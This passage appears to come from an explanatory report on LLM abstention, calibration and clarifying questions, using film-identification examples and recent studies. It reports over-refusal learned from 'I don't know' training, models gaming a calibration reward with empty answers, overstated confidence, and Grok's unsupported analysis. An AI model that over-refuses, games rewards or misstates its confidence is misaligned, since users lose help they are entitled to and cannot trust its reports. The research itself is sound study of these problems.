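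One response is to guarantee coverage only when the permitted miss rate is above a minimum, as the method in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) does. In this example, the minimum would be about 30%. Another is to guarantee coverage only for requests whose samples include the right answer. But 90% coverage on 70% of requests is only 63% overall, so readers should check which requests a claim of 90% coverage for open-ended answers refers to.

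### What a clarifying question is worth

Now suppose the chatbot responds to the beach request by asking "Was it black and white?" We can use the earlier chances that a user would add this clue as the chances of a yes for each film: 0.05 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.1 for the others.

| User's reply | Requests | Best guess | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,255 (23%) | B | 900 (72%) |
| No | 4,291 (77%) | A | 1,900 (44%) |
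| Total | 5,546 | | 2,800 (50%) |

Asking the question raises the chance that the best guess is right from 36% to about 50%. Even a "no" answer helps, because it rules out most of the requests for B and raises the chance that A is right from 36% to 44%.

At a threshold of 0.5, where a wrong title loses as much as a right one gains, the chatbot should name B after a yes and decline after a no. Over 5,546 requests, that gives 900 right titles and 355 wrong ones, a net score of 545, or 0.098 per request. Declining without asking scores 0 per request, and naming A without asking scores −0.28. Asking and then always naming a film scores 0.01, because the chatbot's guesses after a no are wrong more often than right.

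The 0.098 is also the limit on how much the delay can annoy the user before the question stops being worthwhile. If being asked annoys the user by a tenth or more of the value of the right title, the chatbot should just say that it can't tell. If half of all users don't remember whether the film was in colour, regardless of which film they want, the question is worth half as much.

At a threshold of 0.75, the same question is useless by itself, because B at 72% is still below the threshold and the chatbot would decline after either reply. A question is useful only if at least one possible reply would change what the chatbot does next.

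Some systems choose questions by expected information gain, the average amount by which the reply would reduce the entropy of the candidates. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) gives the general method BED-LLM and the medical method MedClarify as examples. This approach favours questions that divide the likely candidates, so it would favour asking about colour over asking about the man's coat. But the gain doesn't depend on the threshold, so a system that maximized it would still ask about colour at a threshold of 0.75, even if it could ask only one question.

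### Whether models ask useful questions

A chatbot gets this benefit only if it asks a good question. *DETOUR* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), from Patronus AI, the company behind BLUR, tested this on 1,011 tip-of-the-tongue requests about films, products and other things. Some requests include a picture, a recording or a video. The tested model can search the web and question a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stands in for the user's memory. The second model has a file with one more clue, nearly always a picture, and instructions to describe the file without drawing conclusions from it.

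In one request, the user wants the name of a film and remembers that one of its actors had been in an action thriller about a man who lost his memory. An attached picture shows the Universal Studios globe, and the memory file shows an astronaut. The thriller is *The Bourne Identity*, which stars Matt Damon, and the astronaut points to his film *The Martian*.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 began by asking which film the user had watched. The second model replied that the picture contained no title and described what was in it. Claude then asked about the actors, the genre, the title, any visible writing, the title again, the plot and the studio before answering *Apollo 13*. That answer fits an astronaut and a Universal film, but it doesn't account for the clue about the actor. 20th Century Fox released *The Martian*, so the Universal globe helps only if the model connects it with *The Bourne Identity*.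 Claude mostly asked for things the user wanted to find out, so it was very unlikely to get a useful reply.

The table shows accuracy on the text-only requests with and without the second model. The correlation is between the number of questions a model asked about a request and whether it got that request right.

| Model | Right with questions | Right without questions | Average number of questions | Correlation |
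|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 31% | 4.5 | −0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 24% | 8.9 | −0.43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 46% | 27% | 2.7 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23% | 11% | 3.5 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 20% | 19% | 0.3 | +0.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 8% | 2.8 | 0.00 |

The best result on all the requests, including those with audio and video, was 36%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model tested on every type of file. Gemini's score fell from 42% to 36%. This is a much smaller drop than the introduction suggests, because it reads as though GPT-5 had fallen from 66% to 36%.

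The researchers think the negative correlations arise because models keep asking the same fruitless questions. The Apollo 13 run fits that explanation, but harder requests would also lead to more questions and more wrong answers, and the researchers didn't control for difficulty. Removing the second model is a better test of whether asking helps, and it cut GPT-5's accuracy by more than half. Qwen3, which asked roughly one question for every four requests, lost almost no accuracy.

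Part of that difference arises because the researchers encouraged the people writing the requests to revise any that GPT-5 could answer with a web search alone. Ordinary requests will often be easier to solve without asking the user a question, so asking should help less on average.

Performance also depended on the prompt, which included one worked example of how to question the second model. With different examples, Gemini's accuracy on 100 requests ranged from 37% to 55%. Examples that discussed the memory file more tended to give better results, though the pattern was statistically significant only for GPT-5. Some of the poor questioning may therefore come from the models' unfamiliarity with the set-up, which a developer could partly correct.

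Tests on medical questions point to the same weakness. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gave models a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and let them question a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis or treatment. The models never asked anything unless prompted to. When the prompt gave them the option of asking, their accuracy was 11.3% lower in relative terms than when they answered from the same starting facts without asking. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

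Repeated and unanswerable questions caused some of the loss in accuracy. For GPT-3.5, removing the repeats and rewriting the conversation as an ordinary paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 points, to slightly above its level when the model asked no questions. The model had obtained useful facts but used them badly when they were scattered through a conversation.

Separating the decision to ask from the writing of the question also helped. In the best version, the model explained what it knew, rated its confidence on a five-point scale three times, and asked another question if the average was too low. This gave a relative accuracy gain of 22.3% over the simple prompt and closed about half the gap to a model that had every fact from the start. Raising the confidence required before answering led to more questions and higher accuracy.

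Newer models still have trouble finding out what they need to know. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) tested ten models and found that good diagnostic reasoning didn't guarantee good information gathering. In *Hx2Dx* (2026), models diagnosed cases more accurately when they received all the evidence up front than when they had to ask for it. Weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest once the right questions had been asked, which suggests that choosing questions was a bigger problem for them than a lack of medical knowledge.

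Final accuracy can hide this weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that one model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60% to 70% of *MediQ*'s cases right from the opening facts alone. They therefore built 5,251 problems in which a program can check whether the model's questions have produced enough information to settle the answer, regardless of what the model then answers.

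Models usually detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, their estimates of the number missing were too low about four times as often as too high. Many models then stopped asking questions too early. A poor first question did little harm if the model kept looking for relevant facts, but in the Apollo 13 run Claude mistakenly kept asking questions that the user couldn't answer.

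### Answering before the clues are in

A drawback of guessing first and asking later is that the guess stays in the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and school mathematics. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

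All 15 models did worse on every task when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole, with an average relative drop of 39%. When the same pieces came in a single message, performance was 95% of the original level. So the pieces contained the necessary information, and the trouble came from receiving them one at a time.

The models often filled in missing details themselves and gave a full solution too soon. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Models that answered early still received the remaining information later, so their low final scores suggest that they kept relying on their first assumptions. But the timing wasn't random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds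 of problem that models tend to answer early.

Repeating all the pieces of an instruction in one last message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, compared with 93 for the original instruction. So if a chatbot has already guessed film A, the user may do better to start a new conversation and give both clues together. A developer could have the software do this automatically after the user answers a question.

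*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation. It notes that the simulated users never correct a wrong assumption, though real people often would. It also partly defends the early answers, since a model that doesn't know what a user wants can reasonably work out what a typical user would mean and offer a provisional answer. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance.

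This objection is stronger for films than for programs. A user can reject "Is it film A?" in a second, but may not notice a wrong assumption in 40 lines of code. The provisional answer still has to look provisional, or the user may not realise there is anything to correct.

### How wording changes what readers believe

Readers pay attention when a model says it is unsure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly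 overestimated the models' accuracy.

Participants trusted an answer less if it began "I am somewhat sure" than if it began "I am sure", and least if it began "I am not sure". Longer explanations increased their trust but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of certainty, a negligible difference. This makes Grok's account of a frame-by-frame analysis more troubling, because detail can persuade readers even when it contains no evidence.

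Matching the wording to the model's confidence brought the participants' estimates closer to its actual accuracy. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence, so no participant used a chatbot that worked this way.

Matching the wording improved the participants' estimates, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no other answer and no way to check. Someone looking for a film can check a candidate by watching its trailer, and a list gives them more candidates to check.

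These experiments varied words and length, so they don't show whether "36%" would work better than "I'm not sure". A number is more precise, but it can mislead more if it is wrong, and in the pictures test from Moonshot AI, models claimed 95% confidence far too often. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also notes that users rarely ask for a number, and argues for ordinary hedges such as "probably".

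Hedges have to match the probability too. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models that had to explain likelihoods in words were generally consistent, but their words were poorly calibrated, and better statistics alone wouldn't fix that. A chatbot could work out the correct 36% for film A and still write "probably", which most readers would take to mean more than half.

### Three replies to the beach request

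The choice of reply and its wording come together in the one-clue request. Here are three ways a chatbot could answer it.

| Reply | Chance that it names the right film | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "It's film A." | 36% | The user may take it as settled |
| "It might be A, but B and C have a scene like that too, and so may others." | 65% | The user may have to check several titles |
| "Was it black and white?" | None yet, then about 50% for one title | The user has to reply, and may not remember |

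The bare title is hard to defend outside a quiz, because it suggests far more certainty than 36%.

The choice between listing candidates and asking a clarifying question depends largely on how easily the user can reject a wrong title. A user who would recognize the right film at a glance should get the list, which includes it 65% of the time and causes no delay. If checking each title means buying a film or reading a long document, it is better to ask. Answers to medical questions are often hard to check too, and the chatbot may then have to decline even after the user replies.

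A chatbot that hedges everything and keeps asking questions would be tiresome. Qwen, for example, asked for more evidence when none was left. Most of the tests above can't measure the annoyance, because a simulated user answers every question and never gives up. A developer who judged a chatbot only by its score on such tests could make it ask far too many questions.

By these calculations, a chatbot should ask a question only when the reply could change the answer enough to justify the delay. If it is 98% sure, it should just name the film. Hedging on every title would also be useless, because the user couldn't tell which ones to check.

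The chatbot can often avoid the delay as well by including the question in its answer, as in "It might be A, but if it was in black and white, B is more likely." A user who remembers the colour can choose without sending another message, and will be right about 50% of the time, the same as if the chatbot had asked. A user who doesn't remember can still try A.

Refusals can be more helpful in the same way, since "I can't identify it" leaves the user with nothing to do next. If the request is too vague, the chatbot can say that many films have such a scene and that an actor's name or a rough date would help. If the details seem distinctive but it doesn't recognise a matching film, it can suggest a web search or a forum where people identify half-remembered films.

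## Train a model to abstain when it should

A developer can also train the model to abstain. Unlike asking for a confidence figure, allowing "I don't know" in the prompt or filtering replies with other software, this changes the model itself. The hard part is getting it to abstain on the right questions, since it may just learn to refuse more often.

### Labelling what the model knows

The early methods trained models on examples of abstention. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the correct ones. It then trained the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. A common variant uses "I don't know" as the training answer for every question the model got wrong.

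Labels based on one attempt are rough, because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question gets the label "I am sure".

R-Tuning still had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three collections of unanswerable questions, which contradict common sense or ask about invented things. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, refused 95% to 99% of them after R-Tuning, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary training on the same training questions without the labels.

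But training with such labels can also cause many false abstentions. In a later experiment, *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on factual questions with the "I don't know" variant. They chose the labels more carefully, using "I don't know" only if the model had failed a question 256 times in a row. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trained model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, whereas the model without this training got 83.0% right.

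### Why refusal spreads

Such over-refusal also occurs on the kind of question used in training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that training with "I don't know" labels cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, from 45% to 29%, and they give two explanations for the drop.

One problem is that the labels become outdated during training. Suppose a model can't name film B from its beach scene when the developer prepares the training data, so the developer labels that example "I don't know". Training on other film questions then improves the model's recall of titles. By the time training reaches the example, the model might be able to answer B, in which case the label would train it to refuse a question it can answer.

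To see how much a model's knowledge shifts, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the questions it already answered best and then retested it on the others. The probability of the right option rose on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where it had started below 50%. This figure overstates the share of stale labels, because it includes small rises, such as from 20% to 25%, that leave the model likely to be wrong.

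The other explanation is that similar questions get opposite labels. A model may know who directed one obscure Western and not another, while its internal representations of the two questions are almost the same. Training it to refuse the question it can't answer then makes it more likely to refuse the one it can. This may be why the model in *DIS-CO* withheld the titles of similar-looking animated films.

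Zhu and colleagues reduce both problems by choosing the examples more carefully. They run a trial round of training and drop the "I don't know" label from any question on which the model improved. Of the remaining questions, they keep those the model was least certain about.

The order of training can matter too. Developers also teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares teaching this before and after teaching models to admit ignorance. Starting with dangerous requests substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct factual answers, while starting with admitting ignorance preserved both.

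### A reward for right, wrong and abstaining

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because it scores the model's current answers throughout training. Wei and colleagues give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues with the answer threshold t set at 0.5, so the model should abstain when its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

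The training method samples several replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group contains one abstention and three wrong titles. If every reply except a right answer gets −1, all four rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives the abstention 0 and each wrong title −1, for an average of −0.75. The abstention's reward is above average and the wrong titles' rewards are below it, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

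Training discourages abstention only when a group has more right answers than wrong ones, which matches the 50% threshold. Wei and colleagues say that one right answer in the group is enough, but that isn't always so. A group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention has an average reward of −0.25, and the abstention's reward of 0 is above that.

### A reward for accurate confidence

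*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

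In the last form, only the term (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence. It is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The reward is then p², which is higher for more likely answers, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The table applies both rewards to the beach request.

| Reply | Chance of being right | Three-way reward | Calibration reward |
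|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", with a confidence of 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| One clue: film A, with a confidence of 36% | 36% | −0.28 | +0.13 |
| One clue: film A, with a confidence of 95% | 36% | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| Both clues: film B, with a confidence of 72% | 72% | +0.44 | +0.52 |

With one clue, a model that maximizes the three-way reward abstains, while one that maximizes the calibration reward answers A and reports 36% confidence. Abstaining is never better than an honest guess under the calibration reward, because the guess has an expected reward of p², which is never negative. Someone looking for a film would probably prefer the honest guess. For a question about medicines, other software would have to withhold answers whose confidence is too low.

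Some forms of the penalty can encourage useless answers. If the reward is only the calibration term, a model can get a perfect score by giving an empty answer with a confidence of 0, and Damani and colleagues found that a model trained this way did so. The logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, can also encourage useless answers. Under it, naming A at 36% would have an expected reward of −0.29, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score higher. In a small game where the model had to predict random draws, the logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time. It didn't do this on real questions, where its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared version.

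### What the two rewards achieved

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When Llama also received retrieved documents, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% of the maths problems that the model with "I don't know" labels had refused, and got 84.6% of them right.

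They also tried adding fixed labels to the reward, giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed 256 times before training. The average share of wrong answers hardly changed, and the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. The researchers suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned, the problem Zhu and colleagues had described.

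Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. The table compares their reward with a reward for accuracy alone. The right-hand columns show averages over six other datasets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: right | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
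| Reward for accuracy | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. Its AUROC there was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for accuracy training, so the confidence figures helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets the error was still 0.21, too high for a user to rely on a stated 36%. The gain was also smaller with the newer Qwen3 8B, whose HotpotQA error fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

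The researchers also had their models discuss possible mistakes before stating a confidence. This helped, but the choice of reward mattered much more. Adding the discussion lowered the error of the model trained for accuracy from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it raised the error of the model trained for calibration from 0.03 to 0.09.

They compared their method with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is the three-way reward on a different scale. The model trained with this reward had a calibration error of 0.31. The comparison is a little unfair, because that model had only learned whether to abstain, and in the test it had to answer every question and state its confidence as a percentage.

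### Training the model or adding a selector

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions.

Their scoring rule gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by 1 − t. They trained the model with thresholds t of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85, which they hadn't used in training. They tried four versions of reinforcement learning and ran each three times with different random seeds.

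The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters. It learned from 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict whether an answer was right. The researchers calibrated its output on another 500 TriviaQA questions, and the system showed an answer only if the answer's estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. They also tried an alternative that needs less compute, which was to calibrate the original model's own P(True) score in the same way.

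The table averages results over both test thresholds, and over seeds where there were several. NQ-Open consists of questions from web searches, and none of the methods used it in training or calibration.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: answers wrong | TriviaQA: points per 100 questions | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: answers wrong | NQ-Open: points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
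| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best of the four reinforcement versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through about 26 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 16 for P(True). Both let through about the same number of wrong answers. Most of the extra answers came at the higher threshold, where P(True) let through only two answers across 2,000 questions. The selector scored higher than P(True) with all three seeds.

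The study was designed to find out which changes to reinforcement learning help, but its results were inconclusive because the differences between the four versions changed direction from one seed to another. The stated threshold also had little effect on the trained models. When it was raised from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions they answered fell by only about two points, even in the version whose reward depended on the threshold.

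Terven and colleagues point out a possible reason. If every sampled reply to a question is an answer, raising t from 0.60 to 0.90 lowers every reward by 0.30. The differences between rewards in the group stay the same, so the model learns nothing about the threshold unless some of the replies abstain.

Reinforcement learning may still be able to teach abstention, since each run used only 504 questions, and Wei and colleagues got large gains with a fixed penalty and a different set-up. But the selector also took much less time to train. Its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, and the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7.

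On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than refusing every question. The selector ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA, but it overestimated how likely they were to be right. At a threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of the answers it accepted should have been right, but only 54% were. Recalibrating it on some graded NQ-Open answers might have helped, but the researchers kept the TriviaQA calibration to test whether it would carry over.

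Part of the shortfall comes from the grading, which counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match a listed one. One person reviewed 150 responses, with labels suggested by ChatGPT, and found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting these grades raised the selector's NQ-Open score from −1.2 to −0.4, which is too close to zero to show whether the selector beats refusing every question. The selector kept its advantage over P(True) on TriviaQA.

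A developer who wanted a selector for film requests would therefore need to calibrate it on marked film requests. Requests to identify a film from a half-remembered scene differ from trivia questions at least as much as web searches do.

### From missing knowledge to missing information

TriviaQA and NQ-Open, like SimpleQA, mostly test cases where the model lacks knowledge. Abstention learned on such questions may not transfer to the beach request, where the prompt gives only one clue and leaves out information the model needs.

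None of these studies tests this transfer directly. R-Tuning's high refusal rates on unanswerable questions suggest that some transfer is possible. But most of those questions contained something odd, such as an invented concept, and a request about a letter on a beach does not. A model that refuses 91% of school maths questions would also refuse many vague requests, but not because they were vague.

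There is better evidence for transfer from missing information to missing knowledge. For a third of their training questions, Damani and colleagues removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both. So much of the doubt in training came from missing information, but calibration also improved on average across datasets that included SimpleQA and TriviaQA, where the main problem is missing knowledge. However, the model learned to state its confidence, not to abstain, and the transfer was partial, with a remaining calibration error of 0.21.

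Several groups have trained models on incomplete questions. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), Gu, Li and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning on questions that lacked a necessary fact. Abstention on such questions rose from 21% to 64% in a Qwen3 reasoning model and from 19% to 53% in one from DeepSeek. After training, the Qwen3 model's reasoning mentioned the missing information in 78% of cases, so the model still answered some questions that it had recognised as incomplete.

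The researchers then trained the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. Gu and colleagues report that, after this training, the models abstained in nearly all the cases where they detected a gap. That result leaves out gaps the models missed.

Their reward may also do harm when a model lacks knowledge. If a question includes the information needed to answer it, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. So if a user fully describes an obscure film that the model has never learned about, any title scores higher than "I don't know". The penalty is meant to prevent over-refusal, and it makes sense for problems that a model can solve by working through them. But on factual questions it rewards guessing, as a plain accuracy test does. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also penalises abstaining on solvable problems. On unsolvable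 ones, it gives 0.3 for abstaining and the full reward only if the model also correctly identifies what is missing.

A developer who wants a model to handle both kinds of gap would probably have to train it on both, with a reward that is lower for a wrong answer than for abstaining, even when the question is complete.

### Training models to ask

Abstaining on a vague request still leaves the user without a film. For incomplete questions, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the most credit for asking a clarifying question, less for a conditional answer, and less still for abstaining. It penalises unsupported assumptions. A conditional answer here would be "If it was in black and white, B is the most likely."

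Rewarding a model for asking questions can easily produce useless ones. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, uses one component to decide whether to ask and another to write the question. The question earns points if it ends in a question mark within 50 words, mentions the missing context, differs from the user's own question and resembles one that a person wrote. These points depend on the question's wording, so a model could earn most of them with a question that the user can't answer.

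*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores the effect of the user's reply instead. A frozen copy of the model gives the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio. If the user wants film B and says yes to "Was it black and white?", the probability of B rises from 18% to 72%, for a reward of ln 4, or about 1.4. Claude's repeated requests for the title in the *Apollo 13* conversation would have earned nothing. The method is weak when the frozen copy has not learned about the film, because even a very useful reply may then barely change the probability.

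### Errors avoided and answers lost

A model trained to abstain nearly always loses some right answers. Under the penalty rule, each right answer lost lowers the score by one point, and each error avoided raises it by t/(1−t) points. Training therefore raises the score when t is above the number of right answers lost divided by the sum of right answers lost and errors avoided. The table gives this break-even threshold, calculated from the published results. The Llama and Qwen2.5 figures are averages over four datasets.

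| Change | Right answers lost per 100 | Errors avoided per 100 | Worthwhile above a threshold of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: three-way reward instead of accuracy reward | 5.7 | 42.8 | 0.12 |
| The same, with retrieved documents | 7.8 | 28.9 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: three-way reward instead of accuracy reward | 10.0 | 57.7 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B: selector instead of the model's own decision, TriviaQA | 18.9 | 29.6 | 0.39 |
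| "I don't know" labels instead of no training, school maths | 80.6 | 9.9 | 0.89 |

A model also loses more right answers for each error it avoids as it becomes more cautious. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, which correspond to answer thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 avoided 7.5 errors per 100 questions and lost 1.1 right answers. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 avoided only 3.6 more errors and lost 6.1 right answers.

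They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains for. At a threshold of 0.75, where each error loses three points, the model trained with +0.5 would score about 3 points per 100 questions and the one trained with 0 about −2.

A model trained with a fixed reward applies the same threshold to everyone. The person at home trying to remember a film had a threshold of about 0.17, so even the 50% rule would withhold titles they would like to see, including film A at 36%. The person asking about two medicines had a threshold of 0.99, so the same model would answer them far too readily. If the model stated an accurate confidence, the software could apply a different threshold for each person.
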